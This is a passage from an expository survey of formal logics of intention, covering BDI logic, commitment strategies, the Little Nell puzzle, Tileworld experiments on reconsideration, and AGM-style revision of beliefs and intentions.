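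Here a is still the agent's own action, but p can come true at any time afterwards. The formula also has Goal where the short definition has Bel, which matters even without a courier. On the short definition, Ann did not intend to deliver the parcel, because she thought she might fail. On Sadek and Bretier's definition she can intend it, because her driving works in all five futures she has chosen.

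Herzig and Lorini object that definitions like this are too weak, because they don't require the action to cause the result. If I want the sun to come up and am going to have breakfast just before it does, I count as intending the sunrise. Their definition also requires the agent to believe that nobody else, including nature, will ensure the result. This excludes the sunrise, but still lets Ann intend a delivery by courier as long as the courier won't go without being asked. *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) adds an attempt between intending and acting. An agent that intends an action tries to do it, and the action takes place if it is feasible.

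Sadek and Bretier also discuss a stronger definition, under which the agent wants to do everything it believes would achieve its goal. Herzig and Longin criticise this because it includes illegal and very costly actions. If I intend to spend a weekend in Paris, but the trains are on strike and the only way to get there is to steal a car, I would be committed to stealing one.

*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh 1991) had already argued that even ordinary persistence can be too strong a requirement. Joe intends to go to Mars so that he will go down in history as a pioneer, and then realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. Ordinary persistence doesn't allow him to give up, because he still believes that he could get there and still has his original reason. We could let agents drop goals that have become too burdensome, but Singh thinks that this makes commitment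 empty. Agents would then keep an intention for as long as it was worth keeping, and an agent that works this out at every moment has no use for intentions.

Singh instead measures commitment by how much effort the agent is willing to spend. The agent fixes the amount when it adopts the intention, and normally reconsiders only after spending more than that. This seems closer to how people give up on things, and it could explain why I don't steal the car. But it requires costs and utilities, which Cohen and Levesque's logic doesn't have.

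### Wanting the operation without the hospital

None of these changes fully solves the side-effect problem. Creel, in a 2007 paper with Christopher Menzel and Thomas Ioerger, admits that the revised theory avoids side effects "for the wrong reasons". Much of the difficulty comes from realism, the requirement that every world the agent chooses be compatible with its beliefs. Sadek requires only that at least one chosen world be compatible with them. An agent can then believe that it is raining without having rain as a goal, though it still can't have a goal that it believes to be false.

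Weaker realism also helps with the dentist example. My chosen futures can include some in which the filling is painless, even if I don't believe they will happen, so pain is no longer one of my goals.

It doesn't help when the side effect follows logically. *Intentions* gives the example of an operation that, by stipulation, entails a day in hospital. Every world with the operation also has the day in hospital, so I can't choose one without the other.

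Meyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Su and co-workers that avoids this by using a neighbourhood semantics for preference. Each world has a collection of sets of worlds, and Goal p is true at that world if the set of worlds where p holds is in the collection. Suppose I have the operation and spend the day in hospital in w1, only spend the day in hospital in w2, and do neither in w3. If {w1} is the only set in the collection, the operation is a goal. The day in hospital is not, because the set of worlds where it happens is {w1, w2}, which isn't in the collection.

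The drawback is that Goal(p ∧ q) no longer implies Goal p. Ann could have the goal that the parcel is at the station and undamaged, without having the goal that it is at the station. This can't be avoided if equivalent formulas are to count as the same goal. Suppose that p logically implies q. Then p is equivalent to p ∧ q, so an agent with the goal p also has the goal p ∧ q. If having a conjunction as a goal always implied having each part as a goal, the agent would also have the goal q, and the problem of the day in hospital would return.

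Singh would rather accept that an artificial agent that intends the operation also intends the day in hospital. No action could achieve the operation without that day, so an outside observer has no basis for saying the agent intends one but not the other. That seems reasonable for specifying a robot, but not for describing what a patient wants.

### From a rough intention to a plan

These repairs all concern when an agent counts as having an intention. They don't explain how the agent moves from a rough intention, such as going to Paris in spring, to a detailed one, such as taking the 7am train on a particular day. Creel's assumption about deferral guarantees that an agent will eventually have a plan, but not that the agent will form it by adding detail to an earlier one.

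Meyer and colleagues suggest borrowing from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how information changes. Hunsberger and Ortiz (2008), in *Dynamic intention structures I*, instead introduce a new structure for representing incomplete intentions and how they develop. They do this partly because collaborators usually fill in the details together, and have to agree on who will act and which objects they will use.

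I think the evidence only partly supports Bratman's view that intention can't be reduced to anything else. He rejected a reduction to desire and belief, whereas Cohen and Levesque start from chosen futures, which are already more settled than desires, and add persistence. They also present their theory as an analysis of the roles that Bratman gave to intention. The lack of plan refinement isn't unique to their approach, because giving Intend its own accessibility relation doesn't specify how an agent fills in a plan either.

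The accidents are better evidence for Bratman. The uncle's death and the sunrise each satisfy one of the definitions, although the agent didn't bring them about by carrying out a plan. Bratman thinks of an intention as something that controls what the agent does, which is hard to express using only the agent's beliefs, its preferences and how long those preferences last. Adding further conditions might still work, since a few counterexamples can't show that every definition fails. Singh gives a more practical reason not to attempt such a definition, when discussing an earlier proposal that intentions are beliefs about one's future actions. If we have to pick out a special class of beliefs to make the definition work, we may as well treat that class as a separate concept and call its members intentions.

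## What do branching futures add, and how firmly may an agent be committed?

Cohen and Levesque build persistence into the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic instead takes intention as primitive and puts persistence into separate axioms, so the same logic can describe agents that give up easily and agents that never do. Each possible world in their logic is a tree of futures, so it can include actions an agent could take but won't.

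As with Bel and Goal, Ann intends φ at a moment if φ is true at that moment in all her intention worlds. The accessibility relations can differ between moments, so her attitudes can change over time. Each step along a branch also has a label that gives the event and whether it succeeds or fails. Rao and Georgeff want to distinguish a thief who robs a bank from one who tries and fails and one who never tries, since the consequences differ.

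### Goals and intentions as pruned trees

A sub-world is a world with some of its branches removed. At the remaining moments, the facts and the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions stay the same. Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to have a sub-world that is a goal world, and every goal world to have a sub-world that is an intention world. They call this strong realism.

Ann's errand shows how the pruning works.

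- The belief world is the whole tree of sixteen futures, where E F s is true and A F s is false.
- The goal world keeps only the seven futures on which the parcel reaches the station, so A F s is true.
- The intention world keeps the five of the seven on which Ann drives at the first step. A F s is still true, and Ann has settled how to begin.

She prunes the belief world for the other platform in the same way, so she intends A F s while believing only E F s. This removes branches on which Ben keeps the bridge closed, although she has no control over him. The intention worlds contain what she is trying to bring about, and whether she succeeds still depends on her surroundings.

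### The axioms

Beliefs obey KD45. Goals and intentions obey only K and D, so they are consistent and closed under implication. Eight more axioms connect the attitudes with one another and with action. In the table, α is a formula that doesn't claim anything is inevitable (more exactly, A does not occur positively in it outside Bel, Goal and Intend). The formula done(e) means that the basic action e has just taken place, and does(e) means that e comes next on every possible future. Neither formula requires e to succeed.

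| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| An agent believes in the options that it has as goals | Goal α → Bel α |
| An agent has as goals the options that it intends | Intend α → Goal α |
| An agent performs the basic action that it intends to do next | Intend does(e) → does(e) |
| An agent believes that it has the intentions it has | Intend φ → Bel Intend φ |
| An agent believes that it has the goals it has | Goal φ → Bel Goal φ |
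| An agent has the goal of having its intentions | Intend φ → Goal Intend φ |
| An agent notices which basic actions have taken place | done(e) → Bel done(e) |
| An agent eventually drops every intention | Intend φ → A F ¬Intend φ |

The first axiom follows from the pruning. If Ann has the goal E F s, each of her belief worlds has a sub-world that is a goal world, and that goal world contains a future where the parcel arrives. That future is also in the belief world, because pruning never adds branches. So E F s is true in every belief world.

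Oddly, the axiom about performing actions implies that if Ann intends to drive next, the actual world has no branch on which she waits, because does(drive) must be true. She also believes the axiom and believes that she has the intention, so her belief worlds have no such branch either. Once she intends to drive at the first step, only eight of the sixteen futures in the picture above remain. Rao and Georgeff accept that an agent with a choice of actions can't act intentionally until it has chosen. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom strict for a different reason, because an agent might sensibly put off what it intends to do.

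The last axiom can't hold for every φ, because agents in this logic intend every logical truth at every moment. They can never drop the intention that "the parcel is at the station or it isn't", for example. Rao and Georgeff mention that the axiom could be restricted to formulas about actions to allow lasting goals of keeping something as it is, but some restriction seems necessary even without such goals.

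### Do goals follow from beliefs, or beliefs from goals?

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, Bel p implies Goal p, while in Rao and Georgeff's, goals imply beliefs. These principles do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different formulas. Cohen and Levesque's worlds each have a single future, and their principle is about what will happen. Rao and Georgeff's agent chooses among the branches inside each world, so their principle is about which options the agent has. The names can confuse readers, because Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism", the name of Rao and Georgeff's principle, for Cohen and Levesque's as well.

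Both principles can hold at once. If the parcel arrives on *some* future of a pruned tree, it arrives on some future of the full tree, and if it arrives on *every* future of the full tree, it arrives on every future of the pruned one. So if Ann's goal worlds were exactly the pruned versions of her belief worlds, Goal E F s would imply Bel E F s, and Bel A F s would imply Goal A F s. The second implication is Cohen and Levesque's principle applied to branching time. Rao and Georgeff avoid this implication by allowing extra goal worlds that are not sub-worlds of any belief world.

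Rao and Georgeff also use these extra worlds to deal with the dentist problem. I believe that a filling always hurts, so it hurts in every goal world that I get by pruning a belief world. If I also have a goal world where the filling is painless, I have the filling as a goal but not the pain, even if I never stop believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff claim that Cohen and Levesque's agents can avoid intending a side effect only if they stop expecting it at some point, but the case of the dentist whose practice closes shows that this is too strong.

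Their own solution has a drawback. It works only if I aim partly at a world that I consider impossible, and no axiom guarantees that I do. If I don't, I intend the pain. The method also doesn't help when the side effect follows logically, as the day in hospital does from the operation.

The strictness of strong realism also depends on how one models other agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a procedure for turning a decision tree into possible worlds. Wherever chance decides something, the procedure makes one copy of the tree for each outcome, until the only branches left are the agent's own decisions. It assigns probabilities to the worlds and payoffs to the paths. A rule such as maximising expected utility then picks the paths that go into the intention worlds.

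If we treat Ben's choices as chance, independent of Ann's, we get four worlds for each platform. In one of them he closes the bridge both times, and Ann has no way to deliver the parcel. She then no longer believes E F s, so strong realism doesn't allow her to have the delivery as a goal, although she can have it if Ben's choices are branches.

### Three strategies of commitment

The axioms so far require Ann to drop her intentions eventually, but they don't say when she may. Rao and Georgeff add a commitment strategy, which they state for intentions that φ should come about on every future:

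| Strategy | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Blind | Intend A F φ → A(Intend A F φ U Bel φ) |
| Single-minded | Intend A F φ → A(Intend A F φ U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel E F φ)) |
| Open-minded | Intend A F φ → A(Intend A F φ U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal E F φ)) |

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an open-minded agent may drop it when success is no longer one of its goals. The "until" here is weak, so an agent can also satisfy it by keeping the intention forever.

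Suppose Ann intends to deliver the parcel, and after the first step Ben announces that the bridge has closed for good. If she is single-minded, she drops the intention as soon as she believes him. If she is open-minded, she drops it too, because under strong realism something she no longer believes to be an option can't be her goal. If she is blindly committed, she has to keep the intention, which requires believing that delivery is an option, so she can't believe Ben. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper describes the blind agent as one that refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. Since she must drop the intention at some point, she will eventually believe, falsely, that the parcel is at the station.

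Now suppose the bridge may still open, but the customer cancels and Ann stops wanting the delivery. If Ann is open-minded, she gives up the goal and with it the intention. If she is single-minded or blindly committed, she has to keep the intention. Every intended option must also be a goal, so Goal E F s has to stay true even though she no longer wants the delivery.

Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true, but the match is only approximate. If Ann merely suspects after one failure that Ben has closed the bridge for the day, she considers at least one world possible in which there is no way across, so she no longer believes E F s. That is enough to release a single-minded agent from her commitment, but a fanatical agent would have to be certain that there is no way across.

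On the other hand, a single-minded Ann can't release herself just by predicting that she will wait, the way she could in linear time. Delivery remains an option as long as each of her belief worlds has a branch on which she drives and gets across. If she settles on waiting at the last step, she is still released, because the axiom about performing actions removes that branch.

Agents can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its aims but doesn't reconsider how to pursue the ones it keeps. The logic does not determine which strategy works best, but researchers later studied this question in experiments with simulated agents.

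### What each agent is sure to achieve

A blindly committed agent that intends A F φ will come to believe φ on every future. By the commitment axiom, the agent either comes to believe φ or keeps the intention forever. A second axiom requires it to drop the intention eventually, so it must come to believe φ. A single-minded agent has the same guarantee if it keeps believing that φ is an option until it believes φ, and an open-minded agent has it if φ remains a goal until then. If the agent's beliefs are also always true, φ itself comes about.

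Rao and Georgeff acknowledge how little this shows. Their proofs never use the axiom that links intention to action, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh exploited this weakness with his example of Helmut Kohl and Mount Everest. The agent also can't control whether the extra conditions hold. Ann, for example, can't ensure that delivery remains an option, because Ben can close the bridge.

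They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will inevitably come to believe it has achieved what it intended, provided it performs only intended actions and "preserves" its beliefs while doing so. Informally, preserving beliefs means that if Ann believes something will hold after an action, she does believe it once she has acted.

However, the formal condition requires Ann to keep the belief only on *some* future after the action, which seems too weak. Suppose she intends to drive at each step, and does so. On some future Ben opens the bridge and she keeps the belief, so she meets the condition. If he closes it both times, she no longer believes that delivery is an option, and the condition requires nothing more of her. But on that future she never comes to believe that the parcel has arrived. Requiring her to keep the belief on every future would repair the proof, but would also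 rule out cases where Ben might close the bridge. Rao and Georgeff do say that they have in mind a world without surprises.

### Little Nell

In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott posed a puzzle that shows why it matters how an agent thinks about its own success. Thomason (2016) tells it in full in *The Little Nell Problem*. Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. Dudley has time to save her, so he forms the intention to. Because he is confident, he also believes she will be saved. When he reviews his plans a moment later, he sees no point in intending something that is going to happen anyway, so he drops the intention and the train kills Nell.

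In linear time, Nell is safe in the single future of each of Dudley's belief worlds, so Bel F safe is true. It would also be true if he believed that somebody else was about to untie her. The formula doesn't show whether her safety depends on him, so if agents drop any intention whose goal they expect to come true, he would drop his intention to save her in both cases.

Cohen and Levesque avoid the disaster by leaving out this rule. Dudley keeps his goal until he believes that Nell is safe *now*, or that she never will be. Thomason objects that this makes agents too stubborn. If Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and a friend then says she will bring some, he can reasonably drop the intention, although he has no beer yet and still thinks he could get some. Thomason considers only these two ways of dropping a goal, but Cohen and Levesque also let an agent drop a goal when he no longer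 believes the reason for it holds. Alex could therefore make his goal conditional on nobody else bringing beer, though he would have to think of that condition in advance.

In branching time, Dudley can believe that there is a future where Nell is safe without believing that she is safe on all of them. If he is single-minded, he has to carry on, since he doesn't yet believe that she is safe and still believes that she can be. Meyer and colleagues write his faulty reasoning as

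Intend A F safe → A(Intend A F safe U Bel E F safe)

and state that it is not valid in this logic. Under strong realism, though, it is valid for a trivial reason. Anyone who intends A F safe already believes E F safe, so the "until" is satisfied at once and commits Dudley to nothing. His mistake is better expressed as Bel E F safe → ¬Intend A F safe, which would mean that nobody could intend to save Nell while believing it possible. Strong realism makes that belief a requirement for the intention.

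Rao and Georgeff's agents are less confident as a result. Thomason thinks that people who intend something normally believe that it will happen, and rely on this belief when they plan. If I intend to spend August in London, I can plan to see a play at the Globe that month. Rao and Georgeff's logic can express that success is possible or that it is inevitable, but not that it will happen. Their Dudley can believe at most that he will succeed if he acts on his intentions and keeps his beliefs while doing so. That belief gives him a reason to keep going.

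It would be too strict to let Alex drop an intention only when he believes that its goal is inevitable. His friend might forget the beer, so the goal isn't inevitable, but Alex should still be free to drop the intention. Thomason raises this point against Andrew Haas, who held that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* be killed. If mere possibilities were reasons, a share that might rise or fall would give me reason both to buy it and to sell it.

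Thomason's own rule uses a conditional: agents should drop an intention if they believe that the goal would come about even if they didn't act on any plan to achieve it. The word "any" matters because Dudley may have two equally good routes to the tracks, and if he didn't take one he would take the other. Nell would be saved either way, but this is no reason to stay at home. The rule gives no clear answer when Dudley and a colleague each promise to save Nell if the other doesn't. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes, but if each foresees this, both go.

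The Little Nell puzzle is weaker evidence for branching time than it first appears, because Dudley also reaches the tracks in Cohen and Levesque's linear-time logic. Meyer and colleagues, who use the puzzle to argue for branching time, note that the computer scientist Moshe Vardi has argued it is far from clear that branching time is better than linear time for computer science. For agents, the clearest advantage of branching time is that it separates what Ann can do from what she will do.

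### A family of logics

Rao and Georgeff did not think strong realism was the only correct constraint. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), they concede that their first logic captures only a weak form of one of Bratman's principles. Under this principle, it is irrational to intend something while believing one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing one will.

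In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff vary the constraints systematically. One set of worlds can contain another or only overlap with it. The trees in one set can be sub-worlds of the trees in the other, contain them as sub-worlds, be identical to them or be incomparable with them. Rao and Georgeff count twelve systems, presumably leaving out the case where the sets share no worlds. By then they also spoke of desires instead of goals.

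Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, compares the three best-known constraints on nine principles based on Bratman's, using results from Rao and Georgeff's later work. Three of the principles require consistency, for example that an agent doesn't intend what it believes impossible. The other six let an agent hold one attitude without another, for example believe something without intending it.

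| Constraint | Meaning | Principles satisfied | Can the agent intend the filling but not the pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong realism | If an agent desires p, it believes that p is an option | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | If an agent believes p, it desires p | 6 of 9 | No |
| Weak realism | If an agent desires p, it does not believe that not-p is inevitable | 9 of 9 | Yes |

The "no" for realism concerns plain goals and intentions, without the persistence that Cohen and Levesque add. Weak realism does best on this list, and it lets Ann have the delivery as a goal even if Ben's choices are separate worlds. But it also demands less than the others, so it can more easily leave room for gaps. Fasli argues that the right constraint depends on the agent's job. An air-traffic controller should be cautious, whereas an agent that trades shares has to pursue aims it isn't sure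 it can achieve. Fasli defines four further systems for such "bold" agents.

### Did the logic need new machinery?

Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, give complete axioms for a family of these logics and algorithms that test whether a formula is satisfiable. The algorithms use tableaux, which break a formula into parts and try to build a model for it, rejecting it if every attempt ends in a contradiction. Their complexity is no greater than that of the underlying temporal logic. Testing satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL, where A or E must stand directly before each temporal operator. It takes doubly exponential time for CTL*, which also allows formulas such as E G F s, "in some future the parcel is at the station again and again".

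In 2000 Klaus Schild showed that the basic BDI logic over CTL* can be expressed in Dexter Kozen's propositional μ-calculus, which computer scientists already used to reason about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. One way to do this is to treat each moment in each world as a single state. Arrows labelled "next" lead from a state to the moments that can follow it, and arrows labelled "bel" lead to the same moment in each belief world. Bel φ then becomes [bel]φ, which means that φ holds wherever an arrow with that label leads, as with [drive]φ in dynamic logic. Goal and Intend have their own arrows.

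The μ-calculus adds operators for repetition. For example, E F s becomes μZ.(s ∨ ⟨next⟩Z), which is the smallest set Z that contains every state where s is true and every state with a "next" arrow into Z. To build this set, we start with the states where the parcel is at the station, add the states one step earlier, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The basic logic therefore needed no new machinery. The μ-calculus can express strictly more, its satisfiability problem is in the same complexity class as that of CTL, and the embedding gave Schild the first axiomatisation of the full theory. The main novelty in Rao and Georgeff's work was the choice of axioms connecting the attitudes, such as strong realism and the commitment strategies. Dam's *CTL\*, and ECTL\* as fragments of the modal μ-calculus* replaced an indirect, five-stage translation of CTL* with a much more direct one.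 But no translation can keep all formulas short, because the exponential-time method for the μ-calculus would then decide satisfiability for CTL*, which requires doubly exponential time.

The attitudes do make it harder to check a finished design. Model checking takes polynomial time for plain CTL, but La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, prove that it becomes PSPACE-complete with belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff had found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1993, but only for worlds with finitely many moments, which excludes systems that run indefinitely.

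In La Torre and Parlato's example, a robot can fetch beer or answer the door. It starts with four belief worlds, since there may or may not be beer in the refrigerator and a person at the door. When it finds no beer, it rules out two of them. Their algorithm has to follow all the worlds at once, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of worlds, although for CTL it grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. It also requires the belief, desire and intention relations as input, and obtaining these from an actual program turned out to be a separate problem.

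## How should intentions change when beliefs or circumstances change?

Under a commitment strategy such as single-mindedness, Ann may drop an intention once she no longer believes that success is possible. The strategy doesn't specify how often she should check whether it still is. Checking all the time would leave her little time for anything else, but if she never checks, she may drive all the way to a bridge that closed an hour ago.

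### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers first measured this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot tries to fill holes while the grid changes around it. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, made both the robot and the grid adjustable. They hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning depends largely on its environment.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to study commitment. Holes appear, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. Its effectiveness is the fraction of available points it scores. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan.

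How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly the world changes and how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. But if the hole vanishes after the bold agent's third step, that agent walks seven more steps to an empty square, whereas a cautious agent would turn to another hole the next time it planned. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose no time by planning before every step.

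The experiments showed the same pattern. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they abandoned hopeless plans and took new opportunities. Later experiments in a richer Tileworld replicated and extended these results.

This supports Bratman's claim that limited time to think is a reason for stable intentions, and his warning that an agent can be too stable. It doesn't test his other reason, coordination. Nobody in this Tileworld relies on the agent to go where it said it would, and none of its later plans depend on the hole it is heading for. Such dependence would presumably make changing course more disruptive.

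### Reconsidering as a decision

A designer who fixes the level of commitment in advance has to guess what the environment will be like. Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent choose while it is running. They combine a belief-desire-intention architecture with a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in which thinking is one more action with its own benefits and costs. In its simplest form, the idea is:

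value of reconsidering = expected value of what the agent would do after reconsidering − expected value of carrying on − cost of the time

Suppose Ann is driving to the bridge to deliver a parcel. If the bridge is closed, carrying on is worth nothing, but by reconsidering she would find another way to send the parcel, worth 8. If it is open, she would carry on even after reconsidering. Reconsidering lowers her payoff by 1 in either case. If the chance that the bridge has closed is 20%, she gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 on average, so reconsidering is worthwhile. At 10% she gains only 0.8, so she should keep driving. This rule therefore makes her less bold and more cautious the faster the world changes.

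Schut and Wooldridge found that agents using their framework outperformed agents with fixed policies. But the agent needs estimates of these values, and producing them also takes time. Ann would save no time if she had to work out all her alternatives to decide whether to think about them.

Reconsidering a plan can take more effort than changing it is worth, as in Bratman's theatre ticket example. A simpler ideal, that an agent should deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions, would therefore have agents deliberate too often.

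van Zee and Icard also treat reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning. They model Tileworld as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities and rewards, and compare several strategies for deciding when to think. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that existing proposals, where they are detailed enough to use, are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. His own account compares individual factors that determine the agent's preferences, so the agent need not work out how desirable each option is overall. If Ann chose the bridge because it was quick, for example, a change in the driving time might be enough to make her reconsider.

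### Why one change leads to others

An agent in Tileworld that gives up on a hole can pick another, but most agents have several intentions that depend on one another. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* uses a household robot called Bobby to illustrate the problem. The first version drops its current task whenever someone gives it a new one. The second keeps its tasks but puts them off until just before the deadline, and arrives at the shop minutes after it has closed. The third schedules tasks at fixed times and can't reschedule them, so when cleaning the house takes three hours, it misses its shopping slot and nobody gets dinner.

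Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge proposed an account of intention revision in 2007. Their agent has separate representations of its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a module for practical reasoning, and it revises intentions and beliefs together. The two are hard to separate because intentions produce beliefs about the future. An agent that intends to buy food can expect to have food in the house, and so it can plan to cook. If it then learns that it has no money, it has to drop its intention to shop, its expectation of food and its plan to cook.

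The account therefore distinguishes strong beliefs, which don't depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which do. However, its rules mostly operate on the formulas that represent the agent's attitudes, and it has no theorem describing the permitted revisions in terms of possible worlds.

### Two databases and a planner

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham starts from what a planning program needs. The planner has one database of beliefs and another of intentions. Each intention is an action with a time, such as (drive, 12) for driving at noon. The planner decides what to add, and each database must remain consistent, both internally and with the other. Shoham leaves open how the planner decides.

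Shoham had little sympathy for the attempt to define intention, and his textbook with Kevin Leyton-Brown calls Cohen and Levesque's approach "the road to hell". Cohen and Levesque's logic is so complicated that, according to *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, nobody investigated whether it had a complete set of axioms or a decidable satisfiability problem. The database view gives intentions a specific role in a program instead of defining them. It also lets researchers extend an established theory of how beliefs should change. Shoham later developed these ideas into a calendar application, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

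van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, list three conditions that Shoham places on the databases:

1. If one intended action immediately follows another, the effects of the first must be consistent with the preconditions of the second.
2. If an agent intends an action, it doesn't believe that the action's preconditions are false.
3. If an agent intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will come about.

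The second condition is weaker than the third. If Ann intends to drive at noon, she believes the parcel will be at the station at one. She doesn't have to believe she will have petrol, as long as she doesn't believe she won't. Shoham makes the second condition weaker because planners often establish an action's preconditions only late in planning, and meanwhile keep planning on the assumption that the action will take place.

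This is also weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, under which Ann must eventually work out how to get petrol. It has the odd consequence that if she believes she will drive to the station and can't do so without petrol, she ought to conclude that she will have some. To avoid this, later formal versions treat preconditions as sufficient for an action to be possible, but not necessary.

### When do intentions fit beliefs?

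Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published the first formal version in 2010. Their formulas include times, so do(drive)₁₂ means that Ann drives at noon, pre(drive)₁₂ that the preconditions for driving hold then, and post(drive)₁₃ that its effects hold at 1 p.m. Her weak beliefs are everything that follows from her other beliefs together with do(a)ₜ for each intention (a, t) to do action a at time t. They called a set of intentions coherent with her beliefs if those beliefs are consistent with there being a possible future in which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold.

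van Zee and Doder show that this is too permissive. Suppose a researcher can afford either a workshop at time 0 or a conference at time 1. On a future where she does nothing at time 0, she has enough money for the workshop then and enough for the conference afterwards. Both preconditions are true on that future, so the intentions count as coherent, although she can't afford to carry out both.

Their repair adds preconditions for whole sequences of actions. The formula pre(workshop, conference)₀ is true only if there is a future where she attends the workshop and can still attend the conference. In the same way, Ann's intentions to phone the station at ten and drive at noon are coherent if her beliefs don't rule out

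E ⋁ₓ pre(phone, x, drive)₁₀

meaning that on some possible future, for some action x at eleven, the sequence is possible. This can be expensive to check. With four available actions and ten free time slots between two intended actions, there are more than a million ways to fill the gap.

The second fault is in what counts as a strong belief. Suppose Ann believes that she will lend out her van at eleven, and that there is no possible future on which she does this and drives at noon. She intends to drive at noon. Her beliefs and intention are coherent under the 2010 definition, because she could keep the van, but adding do(drive)₁₂ to her beliefs produces a contradiction. In the revised logic, strong beliefs include only claims about what happens on some or all possible futures, and whatever follows from those claims. Her plan to lend out the van is a separate intention, which clashes with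 her intention to drive.

Separating strong beliefs from weak ones also helps with the Little Nell problem. Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe is weak because it depends on his intention to save her. The planner uses only strong beliefs, which leave open whether she is saved, so Dudley's weak belief gives him no reason to cancel the rescue.

### Revising beliefs, then intentions

The revision rules extend AGM, a theory named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* uses a version with six postulates. Under the first four, the agent accepts the new information and simply adds it to the old beliefs if it is compatible with them. If the new information is consistent, the revised beliefs are too, and logically equivalent information has the same effect. The last two postulates require that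 learning p and q together has the same result as learning p and then adding q, whenever q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p.

Once the agent has revised its strong beliefs, it revises its intentions. Five further postulates govern this step:

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| P1 | The resulting intentions are coherent with the beliefs. |
| P2 | If the new intention is coherent with the beliefs on its own, the agent adopts it, even if this means dropping every earlier one. |
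| P3 | If the new intention fits with all the earlier ones, the agent keeps them all. |
| P4 | The agent adds nothing except the new intention. |
| P5 | The agent can't restore anything it has dropped without making its intentions incoherent. |

Suppose it is ten o'clock, each action takes an hour, and Ann can do only one thing at a time. She intends to phone the station at ten to reserve space for the parcel, drive at noon, and load the parcel onto the train at one. She then learns that the bridge closes at eleven.

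She first revises her beliefs by giving up the belief that she can drive at noon. Assume her other beliefs stay much the same, so she still thinks she can drive at ten, and now thinks this is the only way to get the parcel to the station.

She must drop the intention to drive at noon. She also can't keep both of the others, because she can load the parcel at one only if she drives at ten, which is when she had planned to phone. The postulates allow her to keep either the phone call or the loading, with no preference between them. If she keeps the loading, her weak beliefs imply that she will drive at ten, but the planner still has to add that intention to the database.

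Suppose the planner reacts to the news by proposing to drive at ten, and Ann revises with the news and the proposal at once. By P2, she adopts the new intention. She has to drop the phone call, but loading the parcel still fits, so by P5 she must keep that intention. She ends up intending to drive at ten and load the parcel at one, which is what we would want.

The result can be worse if she responds to the news before the proposal. After the news, she may keep only the phone call. When the planner then proposes driving at ten, she drops the call too, and her only intention is to drive. Revision doesn't restore her intention to load the parcel, which she dropped earlier. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* makes the same point with someone who must choose between eating out and going to the dentist. It is safer to wait for the new proposal before deciding what to drop.

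### What the representation theorem says

The postulates restrict the results of revision but don't specify a method. According to the representation theorem, a revision method satisfies them if and only if it can be described by a plausibility ranking and a selection function. The ranking orders possible trees of futures by how plausible the agent finds them, with the trees that fit its current beliefs at the top. After learning something, the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible trees where the new information is true. The selection function then chooses the new set of intentions given the revised beliefs. The theorem covers beliefs and intentions only up to a fixed time, because a single formula can't generally express everything an agent believes about an endless future.

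The theorem is informative about beliefs because a designer can choose any suitable ranking and be sure that the resulting method satisfies the postulates. It adds much less about intentions, since the five conditions on the selection function repeat P1 to P5.

The paper gives one concrete method, which also covers repeated revisions. The agent stores a numerical ranking of possibilities by plausibility, so it knows what to believe next if it turns out to be wrong. For instance, Bobby thinks it most plausible that it can afford both food and cleaning equipment, then either one but not both, then only the cheaper one, and finally neither. When Bobby learns that it can't afford both, it moves to the second possibility and believes that it can still buy either one.

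The agent considers the new intention first, then goes through the earlier ones in order of time and keeps each one that fits. Bobby keeps the intention to buy food, which it planned to do first. But when Ann learns only that the bridge is closing, this method keeps the phone call and drops the loading, so she reserves space for a parcel she no longer plans to send. The method satisfies every postulate, but the database doesn't record that the call was for the sake of the delivery.

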